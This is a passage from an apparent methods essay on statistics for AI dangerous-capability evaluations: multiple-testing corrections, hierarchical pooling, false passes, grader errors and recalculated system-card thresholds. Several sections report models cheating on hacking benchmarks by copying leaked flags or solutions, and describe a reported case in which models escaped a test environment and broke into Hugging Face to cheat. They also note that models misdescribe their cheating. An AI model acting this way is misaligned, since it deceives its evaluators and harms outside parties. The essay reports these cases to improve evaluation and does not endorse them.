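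The hierarchical model is more reliable, but it also misses more real differences. Among the 28 pairs of schools, it correctly identified only about 0.1 differences per simulation, compared with about 1.2 for the separate analyses. In other cases pooling is less strict than a correction. On average math scores in US states, which differ a lot, it found more significant differences than the false discovery rate correction that official statisticians were using.

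Gelman and colleagues also question the purpose of a correction, which is to avoid declaring an effect when the true effect is exactly zero. They think exact zeros are rare in social science but accept that such zeros make sense in genetics. Capability tests may be closer to genetics, since a model that can't exploit a certain kind of software flaw may fail every attempt at a task that requires it. Luettgau and colleagues ran several AI models ten times on each task in GAIA, a test of general assistants, and on most tasks a model either always succeeded or always failed.

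Researchers already cite this argument as a reason not to correct for multiple testing. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret scientific conclusions, made no correction because its statistical models pooled data across participants and conclusions. I'm not sure pooling is enough reason to skip the correction.

Pooling protects only the estimates that share a distribution. It would not shrink a comparison between two fixed groups, such as laypeople and scientists, so the argument works in an AI evaluation only if the evaluator pools the tasks.

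### Four hundred attempts, worth 220

A hierarchical model makes use of dependence between tests. Dependence complicates p-value corrections, and in the worst case the evaluator must use the much stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli cutoffs.

Results from attempts at the same task are correlated because the attempts share its difficulty. Different tasks can require the same skill, so a model that is good at reverse engineering will tend to succeed on every task that needs it. Test writers also build many tasks from one template. Because a single AI model makes all the attempts, a badly configured tool or a tendency to refuse can lower every score.

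The usual measure of the loss of information is the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With a beta distribution, ρ equals 1/(w + 1), or 1/11 in the example. The design effect is then 1.82, so the 400 attempts provide as much information about the average success rate on tasks of this kind as one attempt at each of 220 different tasks would.

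Making 100 attempts per task instead of ten would raise the effective sample size only from 220 to 400, and no number of attempts at the same forty tasks could raise it above 440. Doubling the tasks to eighty, with ten attempts each, would raise it to 440. The effective sample size is smaller if the tasks are related. For example, forty tasks in eight families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between the true success rates within a family, would represent the wider range of tasks about as well as 13 unrelated tasks.

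Published results often leave out what a reader needs for this calculation. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which flagged four of 328 prompts as producing a harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't say how many responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per response, or how strongly responses to the same prompt were correlated.

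### What NIST and AISI have estimated

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended this kind of analysis in February 2026. Its report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. A safety evaluator usually needs generalized accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the suite.

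Keller and colleagues estimated generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which are hierarchical models for outcomes such as right and wrong answers. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer are the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties come from a shared distribution. The chance of a correct answer is 27% when difficulty exceeds ability by 1 and 12% when it exceeds ability by 2.

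They fitted these models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the accuracy estimates were similar to those from simpler methods, but the uncertainty was smaller. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model had the narrowest confidence intervals, followed by an average that made proper use of repeated trials, and then a plain average of the scores.

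The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, including one about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. NIST points out that the method offers some ways to check them. These checks can be informative with hundreds of ordinary questions and 22 models, but they will be much weaker with forty hacking tasks and one model.

The mixed models also show where the variation comes from. A set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made up of word problems about tables and the other a test of logical fallacies. The AI models tended to answer each table problem consistently, but some problems were much harder than others. The fallacy questions were more alike in difficulty, and the answers to them were less consistent. An evaluator should add questions to the first task and attempts at each question in the second.

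AISI has used hierarchical models on hacking tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by several governments in which AISI led the cybersecurity part. Two AI models made ten attempts at each of 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from the easier InterCode. The best-fitting statistical model was a beta-binomial, like the one in the example above, with tasks grouped by benchmark. Success depended most on the benchmark, and changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. Uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts per task and then leveled off, as expected when most of the remaining variation is between tasks.

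One rule in Luettgau and colleagues' framework would be unsafe for clearances. It treats two AI models as equivalent if one model's uncertainty interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose an older model has 20 successes in 200 attempts, with an interval of 6% to 15%, and a new one has two in ten, with an interval of 3% to 56%. Under the rule, they would count as equivalent, although the new model's success rate could be several times higher. Testing the new model less would make this result more likely, because its interval would be wider.

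### One score for the whole suite

An evaluator who has modeled the tasks together may want to report a single composite score. For hacking, AISI reports a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. To show the uncertainty, AISI recalculates each score 1,000 times, resampling both the tasks and the runs.

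A time horizon is useful for following a trend. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The measure is less useful near the top of the scale, because only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the suite could not measure the upper limit of the model's ability.

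Composite scores also depend on the mix of tasks. When Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the questions is 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. In their hierarchical model, overall performance was midway between the coding and reasoning scores.

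For dangerous capabilities, either kind of average can hide a serious risk. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts at each of forty tasks has the same average as one that always succeeds on two tasks and always fails on the other 38. If one of those two tasks is enough to cause serious harm, the second model is far more dangerous. Seah and colleagues similarly found that, in tests for fraud and data leaks, separate rates for each type of scenario may be more informative than a single global rate.

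### When the exception is real

Estimating each task's rate avoids the problem with averages, but shrinkage can still hide a real danger. Suppose the model in the first example succeeds on six of ten attempts at a virology task. With the same shared distribution, its estimated success rate is 32.5%. Refitting the distribution with this result included raises the estimate to about 44%, still well below the observed 60%.

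If the virology task is like the others, the lower estimate is sensible, because the highest of forty scores is usually partly due to luck. But an AI model may have trained on a lot of virology and little else that the suite tests. Gelman and colleagues justify pooling by assuming that the evaluator has no prior reason to expect one result to be higher than another. They acknowledge that this assumption is harder to satisfy when the outcomes come from very different areas.

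One solution is a shared distribution with a heavier tail, which allows for a few exceptional tasks. Suppose the evaluator assumes that 95% of tasks follow the original distribution and that the other 5% could have any success rate. The estimate for the virology task rises from 32.5% to 52%, while the estimate for a task with two successes hardly changes, from 12.5% to 13%. However, forty tasks provide little evidence about how common exceptions are, and the virology estimate depends on that assumption. If the evaluator assumes 1% instead of 5%, it falls to 42%.

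Another solution is to group the tasks by threat, so that a virology result affects the estimates for other virology tasks more than those for hacking tasks. Drug researchers have grouped side effects in a similar way for two decades. Berry and Berry's *Accounting for multiplicities in assessing drug safety* (2004) uses three levels: types of side effect, the body systems they belong to, and all the body systems together. If several heart problems are more common among patients taking a drug, each is more likely to be a real side effect than if the problems were spread across different body systems.

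Their model also assumes that, within each body system, the drug has no effect on some share of the side effects and that its effects on the rest follow a normal distribution. Carragher (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals*, tested how much allowing for zero effects matters by simulating 500 trials with 450 patients per arm. The simulations covered 45 types of side effect in eight body systems, and the drug raised the rates of nine of them.

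| Method | Real side effects detected | False signals per trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 97% | 1.36 |
| Bonferroni | 72% | 0.02 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 89% | 0.23 |
| Hierarchical, without exact zeros | 99.8% | 1.16 |
| Berry and Berry | 96% | 0.02 |

Berry and Berry's model produced as few false signals as Bonferroni and missed far fewer real side effects. But the hierarchical model that didn't allow effects to be exactly zero produced almost as many false signals as no correction, so pooling alone doesn't remove the need for one. An evaluator who expects an AI model to lack some capabilities completely should include that possibility in the statistical model. A drug trial also has a control group, which shows how often each problem occurs without the drug, while an AI evaluator would again have to know each task's false-success rate.

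The simulation also favored grouping. Seven of the nine real side effects made up an entire body system, and the other two shared another. Carragher found smaller differences between the methods when the side effects were unrelated. None of this tests the case that worries critics most, a single real danger in an otherwise harmless group. In *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024) reviewed 18 methods of this kind and confirmed that a lone signal loses strength in the Bayesian ones. They also found that results are sensitive to how researchers group the side effects, and they found little evidence that anyone uses the methods in practice.

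The evaluator can compensate by acting on a lower probability when the harm would be severe. In the first example, the task with two successes had a 6% chance of exceeding the 25% danger line. If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should act on any probability above 1/21, or about 5%, and so would still flag this task after shrinkage.

Some tasks may be too important to pool. Drug researchers often sort side effects into three tiers: those they specified in advance, those that emerge during the trial, and rare events that experts examine one by one. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues note that Berry and Berry meant their model only for the second tier. An AI evaluator could likewise name a few tasks of special concern in advance, keep them out of the pool, and have experts read the record of every success on them.

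Those few tasks would still need a correction if a pass on any of them can stop a release, but with three tasks the Bonferroni cutoff falls only to 0.017. The ten-attempt task with a 5% false-success rate would still need three successes to pass, so the correction would not reduce power.

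## How a false pass arises

The calculations so far have used an assumed false-success rate, usually 5%, with no account of what would cause the false successes. In cancer genetics the cause is physical, since genes mutate at random whether or not they drive cancer. To break into a company network, a language model has to find a weakness, exploit it and move from one machine to the next, which it can't do by luck.

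Many hacking tasks end with a "flag", a secret string that the model has to find and submit. Guessing the flag is the closest thing to a lucky pass. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its records of 40 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark built from hacking competitions. Every model had tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some had done so on most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

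A model can falsely pass such a task by guessing, because the grader makes a mistake, or because someone left the answer where the model could find it. If guessing were the only source of error, the false-success rate would be practically zero, and one success would be enough to reject the null hypothesis. Because there are other sources, the evaluator's estimate of that rate has to include false passes caused by the task's tools and grader as well as by luck.

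### Forty tasks with a 1% error rate

Suppose the estimate is 1% per attempt, the errors are random, and a model makes ten attempts at each of forty tasks. If it has none of the capabilities, its chance of at least one success on a given task is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

so about 3.8 of the forty tasks will show at least one success by error alone. The chance of two or more successes on a task is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.0043.

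These are the p-values for one success and for two.

Now suppose that thirty tasks show no successes, five show one, three show two and two show six. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 0.05 keeps the five tasks with at least two successes, because its cutoff at rank five is 5 × 0.05/40 = 0.00625. Bonferroni's cutoff is 0.00125, so it keeps only the two tasks with six successes. The next table gives the results for other false-success rates.

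| False-success rate | p-value for one success | p-value for two | Passes, uncorrected | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.010 | 0.00004 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 0.049 | 0.0011 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.096 | 0.0043 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.086 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The assumed error rate affects the number of passes more than the choice of procedure does. In every column, passes fall from ten in the top row to two in the bottom row. All three columns agree at error rates of zero and 5%, and at 1% Benjamini–Hochberg gives the same list as no correction.

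The three tasks with two successes drop off the Benjamini–Hochberg list once the false-success rate per attempt exceeds about 1.2%. Estimating a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 10,000 attempts by a model known to lack the capabilities, 25 times as many as the whole suite uses.

### Errors that repeat

The table also assumes that errors are independent across attempts. Suppose one task in a hundred has a broken grader that accepts any answer, and the other graders are perfect. The average false-success rate is still 1%, but a harmless model fails every attempt on most tasks and passes all ten attempts on a task with a broken grader. The evaluator would compute a p-value of 0.01¹⁰ for that task, and the pass would remain significant after any correction. A suite of forty tasks has a 33% chance of containing at least one broken grader.

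A correction can remove false passes caused by random errors, but it will usually leave those caused by systematic errors. In the example, the two tasks with six successes are the least likely to have passed by luck, and an evaluator should check them for a broken grader or a leaked answer.

### Guessing from the answer choices

Evaluators know the rate of lucky answers in advance only for multiple-choice questions. With four options, the rate is 25%, so a model guessing at random needs at least 33 correct answers out of 100 to reach a p-value below 0.05. False passes on these tests are due to chance, so correcting for multiple tests works as intended.

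A null hypothesis of 25% accuracy stops working for a four-option test when the options give the answer away. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, gave three models the answer choices, without the questions, from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 items, while three independent random guessers would all do so on about 20. A model that got those 405 right and guessed the rest would score 49% on average. Tested against 25%, that score would be highly significant, and adding more questions of the same kind would lower the p-value further.

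The researchers removed the 405 items, which may have been slightly too strict. *BenchMarker* (2026) points out that a model can sometimes infer the missing question from the options. Given a soda can, motor oil, medicine and styrofoam plates, a model might choose the can simply because it is the only drink. It might also choose the can after inferring that the question is about recycling, which takes some real knowledge.

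### Grading mistakes

Open-ended answers need a grader, which may be a person, another language model or a set of software tests. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a language model's grading of legal answers with human grading. The model wrongly accepted 0.9% of all the answers, but only 28% of the answers were wrong, so it accepted about 3% of the wrong answers. The p-value calculation should use the 3% rate. The model also rejected 15% of the right answers, which would be false failures in a dangerous-capability test.

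Audits of coding benchmarks usually report the share of passes that are wrong. SWE-bench Verified runs tests on models' fixes for real software bugs. For *SWE-Proof* (2026), an automated auditor wrote extra tests to distinguish each accepted fix from the correct one, and these overturned 26.8% of the passes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an audit in which 68 of 877 accepted fixes (7.8%) failed the developers' own broader tests. In another check, 260 of the 877 behaved differently from the reference fix. When people examined 77 of the suspicious cases, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about 51.

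You can't use such a figure directly in a p-value calculation. If 7.8% of a model's passes are wrong and it passes half its tasks, the grader accepted about 7% of its wrong answers. If it passes 90% of its tasks, the grader accepted about 41% of its wrong answers, because the model gave far fewer of them.

Grading mistakes also tend to be systematic. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested a benchmark's grader by planting faults in the records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs that skipped a required laboratory check. An evaluator who assumed a 9% error rate would be badly wrong about any task where that check matters.

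*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found faulty grading in seven. In KernelBench, which tests programming for graphics chips, weak tests raised scores by 31 percentage points. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes an agent that had to work out the duration of a route. It answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the grader marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

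Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that does nothing. It scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because some requests are impossible and the correct response is to change nothing. Evaluators could easily run this check on any suite, but it gives only a lower bound on the rate of false passes, because an agent that does nothing will never find a loophole.

A capable model might find several ways to pass a task without completing it, so its false-success rate could be higher than that of the weak model on which the evaluator measured it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a grader's error rates can depend on the runs it grades, and that evaluators can't in general carry them over from one agent to another. Often there is no measured rate to carry over. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) could not combine the sources of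 error for any of the several widely used agent benchmarks it examined, because nobody had measured the graders' reliability in a usable way. A rule-based grader can still be wrong, even though it always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

### Leaked answers and cheating

Hacking challenges from past competitions often have solutions online. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved Cybench tasks using solutions found online three times and o3 did so once, while nine other models, most of them older or less capable, never did. In another case, agents found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

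Leaked answers can account for much of a score. *CTFusion* (2026) tested a hacking agent on NYU CTF Bench, a public set of challenges. The agent solved 12.59% of them without web access and 24.07% with it. The researchers found 71 cases of cheating, and in 63 the agent had copied the flag from an outside source. On one challenge, it installed a software package that contained every flag in the benchmark.

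In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models once on each of 23 Cybench tasks, with web search available and no instruction against using it to find answers. The models passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes (37%) involved cheating. CAISI had called successful cheating "relatively rare" on most of its benchmarks. The newer study used later models and gave them dedicated search tools, which probably explains part of the difference. Some people would also hesitate to call these searches cheating, since nobody had forbidden them.

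A pass that involved cheating does not show that the model lacks the capability. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, only eight of them cleanly. When Kouremetis and colleagues told it to solve the challenges legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly. Across all the models, clean passes rose from 132 with no such instruction to 174 with the strictest one, while total passes fell only from 210 to 185. These figures are noisy because each task was run once, but many of the models that looked up an answer could evidently have solved the task without it. An evaluator who counted the 78 cheated passes as failures would, in many of those cases, have missed a capability the model had.

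How evaluators treat cheating can change a result far more than sampling error does. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at 50% reliability. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement.

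Some forms of cheating are themselves evidence of dangerous ability. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to get information that would help them cheat. Any resulting pass on the test would be false, but the break-in is better evidence of dangerous hacking ability than a pass would have been. By contrast, CAISI describes a test in which GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific flaw to make a server unresponsive, but instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. That success is weak evidence that the model can exploit software flaws.

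### Thresholds set by a few experts

Evaluators often set a danger threshold at the level of human experts, so the result depends on the experts' average as well as the model's score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an expert average of 21.1% for comparison, on 107 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. If an average like this came from ten experts whose scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, its 95% confidence interval would run from 14% to 28%.

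A model that scores 30% on the 107 questions would have a p-value of about 0.02 if the evaluator treated 21.1% as exact. Allowing for the uncertainty in the experts' average raises it to roughly 0.05. If the ten experts happened to be weak, every model tested against the threshold has the same advantage. To reduce the uncertainty, the evaluator has to recruit more experts. More attempts by the model don't help, and neither does a correction across tasks, because it treats the threshold as fixed. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, accordingly calls for human baselines that are themselves statistically robust.

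### The best of many attempts

Some evaluators count a task as passed if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a false success, a model without the capability passes such a task 9.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% of the time with a hundred. In a suite of forty tasks, a hundred attempts per task would produce about 25 false passes.

Random error causes false passes, and a p-value that accounts for the number of attempts corrects for it completely. With this correction, one success in a hundred attempts has a p-value of 0.63. Readers can't calculate this p-value if the evaluator reports the success but not the other 99 attempts. A genuine success is still a sign of danger, even if it comes on the hundredth attempt.

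Choosing the best of many setups is harder to spot. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 10% with each. By luck, the best prompt will score about 16%, but on new questions it would average 10%. The Network advises choosing prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another, with perhaps 70–80% of the questions used for tuning and the rest for the final test.

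### Reading the transcript

A multiple-testing correction raises the standard of evidence for a doubtful pass but adds no evidence. The transcript, a record of the model's actions, can often show directly whether the model has the skill being tested. If the model found the vulnerability, wrote an exploit and retrieved the flag, the evaluator doesn't need a p-value to know that it can do this. A pass is not evidence of skill if the transcript shows the model searching for the published solution, however small the p-value.

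Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that before calling a score misleading, a reader should establish that the task exposed a shortcut, the model used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. A model that opens a file containing the answer but doesn't use it has not received a false pass. In one of their cases, a model had to discover an efficient sorting method. It submitted a published solution, with no sign in the transcript that it had searched for one, and received full marks.

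Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that reading a few transcripts closely is more useful than running more attempts. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Excluding those tasks roughly doubled the share that models completed on all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the faulty tasks had made the models look less capable than they were. An evaluator who reads only the transcripts of passes will therefore remove false alarms but won't find the cases where a faulty task hid a model's ability.

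AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* states that its staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and that to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating remains in them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the share of runs with an attempt to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

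Large evaluations produce too many transcripts for people to read, so evaluators use language models to read them. CAISI found it useful to start with models that flag too much and then have people check the flags. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their model missed signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, so they added a keyword search and human review. Review can also be expensive. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that outside reviewers of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of computing credit in six days.

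False flags become a problem when real cases are rare, as *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) found with automatic checks on educational software. If one transcript in a thousand contains cheating, a reader that wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones will raise about ten false flags for every real case. At the rates of cheating in AISI's tests, the same reader would flag roughly ten real cases for every false one, if it caught most of them.

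The reader has to judge what the model did, because the model's own account is unreliable. AISI found that models, when asked, described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. Some passes also leave almost nothing to read, because a multiple-choice answer may be a single letter, and a model that memorized a solution during training doesn't need to search for it.

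### Repeating the task

Repetition works best against random errors. In the example with forty tasks, Benjamini–Hochberg and Bonferroni give different results for the three tasks with two successes in ten. The evaluator could run thirty new attempts on each of these tasks and require at least three successes. If the false-success rate is 1%, a model without the capability would meet that requirement 0.3% of the time on each task, and about 1% of the time on at least one of the three. A model with a true success rate of 20% would meet it 96% of the time on each task. The 90 extra attempts are less than a quarter of the number already run.

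Failing to reproduce a pass does not show that the model lacks the capability. A model with a true success rate of 5% will reach three successes in thirty attempts only 19% of the time. The evaluator also has to fix the number of new attempts, or the rule for stopping, in advance, because otherwise someone who wants the pass to disappear can stop after a run of failures. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running attempts on tasks where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are stable, which would direct most of the effort to doubtful tasks like these three.

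Repeating a task does not correct systematic errors, since a broken grader will accept the same wrong answer again. The evaluator has to change whatever might be at fault, for instance by blocking internet access, replacing the flag or using a different grader. Shao and colleagues compared scores obtained through a shortcut with scores on the same tasks without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the differences ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, so in the worst cases the shortcut accounted for the entire score. Telling the model not to cheat is less effective. Eight of the 22 models that Kouremetis and colleagues tested obtained at least one pass by cheating, despite a warning that cheating meant automatic failure.

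Uplift trials are the hardest case. The more able participants may, by chance, be assigned to the group with the model. Reading a participant's transcript can show that the model gave useful advice, but not that the group would have done worse without it. Only another trial could show that, so a correction is more useful here than on an automated hacking task.

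## Whether published passes survive a correction

To correct a published pass, a reader needs the threshold, the number of attempts, a measure of how much the results varied, and the number of other tests in the family. Developers have seldom published all of this. Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released between 2023 and May 2025, including the GPT-4 technical report and the system card (the safety report published alongside a model) for Claude Opus 4. Only one result came with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None came with the information needed to allow for dependence between trials.

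Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it covered rates of harmful output rather than dangerous capabilities, but the same gap would prevent anyone from correcting a pass. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 lists four flagged prompts out of 328, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. If a developer reported only "1%", readers couldn't tell whether it came from one prompt in 100 (an interval of 0.03% to 5.4%) or 100 in 10,000 (0.8% to 1.2%).

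### Ten thresholds for Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has enough detail for a rough recalculation. Its automated biology tests compared the model with numerical thresholds that Anthropic calls benchmarks of notable capability. There are ten thresholds if each line counts separately, and Anthropic reports that the model crossed six.

Five of the ten concern known biological weapons. Two long virology tasks each have a threshold score of 0.80. The threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test is the average score of human experts, 0.221. A test of evading companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders has two thresholds, one for low concern and one for high.

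The other five concern skills that could help develop new weapons. In one test, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform an unknown function, then design better ones. Anthropic compared its scores on both tasks with the 75th-percentile and top scores among 57 people who work in biology and machine learning. In another test, the model had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's protein shell would assemble correctly, and the threshold was the score of an existing protein model.

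Anthropic ran eight attempts at the RNA test and eight at each version of the virus-shell test, and plots each result. It plots a 95% confidence interval for the Virology Capabilities Test. It reports the two long virology scores without the number of attempts, and it doesn't mention correcting any of these results for multiple tests.

Anthropic gives no p-values for these passes either. The p-values in the next table are new calculations that depend heavily on the assumptions in the third column. The null hypothesis in each row is that the model's true performance is at or below the threshold. For the tests with eight attempts, the table uses a sign test, which counts how many attempts fall above the threshold. If the model's typical result were exactly at the threshold, each attempt would have an even chance of falling above it, and all eight would do so with probability 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.0039.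 The corrections cover all ten comparisons, and the four thresholds for which Anthropic reports no crossing have p-values of 1.

| Pass | Result and threshold | Assumptions | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 | Bonferroni at 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 against 0.221 | 100 independent questions; expert average exact | about 10⁻¹⁴ | Survives | Survives |
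| RNA prediction | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | All eight attempts above the line | 0.0039 | Survives | Survives |
| RNA design | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | All eight attempts above the line | 0.0039 | Survives | Survives |
| Virus-shell prediction | Above an existing protein model | All eight attempts above the line | 0.0039 | Survives | Survives |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.87 against 0.80 | Eight attempts; standard deviation 0.10 | 0.044 | Fails | Fails |
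| Long virology task 1 | 0.81 against 0.80 | Eight attempts; standard deviation 0.10 | 0.39 | Fails | Fails |

Without a correction, five of the six passes are significant at 0.05; the exception is the first virology task. Under both correction procedures, the second virology task is no longer significant either, but the other four passes still are.

Three of the four surviving passes are fragile. If one attempt in each of the eight-attempt tests had fallen below the line, their p-values would rise to 9/256 ≈ 0.035. They would still be significant without a correction, but both procedures would remove them, leaving only the Virology Capabilities Test. If Anthropic listed the score of every attempt, readers could determine whether four passes survive or one, and could use a more powerful test that accounts for how far each attempt was above the line.

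The result also depends on which tests are counted as one family. Including the system card's four cybersecurity evaluations makes fourteen tests and lowers the Bonferroni cutoff to 0.0036, so even eight attempts out of eight above the line would not be significant. Benjamini–Hochberg would still keep all three passes, because its cutoff at rank four would be 0.014. Anthropic also tested several snapshots of the model from different stages of training, and if a pass by any snapshot counted, the family would be larger still.

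### Where the threshold is uncertain too

The sign test treats each threshold as exact, but 57 people give only an estimate of the 75th percentile. If they were a random sample of the specialists Anthropic wants to compare with the model, the 95% interval for this threshold would run from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of all such specialists.

On the prediction score, the model beat the 75th percentile by some margin, since it also beat the 90th percentile of the 57 participants. For that score to be below the true 75th percentile, at least 51 of the 57 would have to come from the bottom three-quarters of the field, which has about a 0.6% chance of happening. With a p-value of 0.006, the pass would survive Benjamini–Hochberg but narrowly fail Bonferroni. For the design score, Anthropic reports only that the model beat the 75th percentile, so a slightly weak group of participants could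 account for the pass.

More attempts wouldn't fix the virus-shell test either, because Anthropic scored every attempt on the same 1,000 sequences. The score is the chance that the model ranks a working shell above a failed one. If half the sequences work, the choice of sequences alone gives such a score a standard error of around 0.02. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 over the protein model could disappear on a new set, even if all eight attempts showed it.

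The long virology tasks have the scores closest to the threshold. If the standard deviation between attempts is 0.10, Anthropic would need about 270 attempts for an average of 0.81 to be significantly above 0.80, and about 660 with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. If it is 0.05, the second task would have a p-value of about 0.003 after eight attempts and would survive both corrections, but the first task would still be far from significant.

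Small changes to a test can also move its score by more than 0.01. When Anthropic updated the Virology Capabilities Test to work with newer models, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but a similar change to the first virology task could easily move its score of 0.81 below the threshold. Hundreds of extra attempts to confirm the pass wouldn't be worth running, since a score of 0.79 would hardly be reassuring.

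The DNA screening test has the opposite problem, because its threshold could miss a very capable model. To reach the low-concern line, a model has to meet every grading criterion for all ten pathogens, using at least one method. Mythos 5.1 did so for one pathogen. A model that succeeded with each pathogen 90% of the time would succeed with all ten using a given method only 35% of the time. Anthropic also doubts the automatic grader, which can reject valid designs and accept ones that wouldn't work, and plans to drop the test.

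### Passes that survive any reasonable correction

The result on the Virology Capabilities Test doesn't depend much on the assumptions. Even if the true expert average were 40% instead of 22%, a score of 58% on 100 independent questions would have a p-value of about 0.0002, well below the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.005. The pass shows that the model knows more than the average expert about practical laboratory problems in virology, but not whether someone could use this knowledge to make a weapon.

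Claude Mythos Preview's record on AISI's six longest hacking tasks is even clearer, because the model completed all six on every attempt. A few attempts per task would be enough for the result to survive correction. If a model without the necessary skill had a 1% chance of a false success on each attempt, two successes in two attempts at one task would have a p-value of 0.0001. At a false-success rate of 10%, which would be very high for tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, three successes in three attempts would have a p-value of 0.001. Both p-values are below the Bonferroni cutoff for forty tests.

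### Results that a correction can't settle

Some published results have no useful p-value. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training could plan and run a simulated influence campaign. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but it classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people. Even a very small p-value would not resolve either problem.

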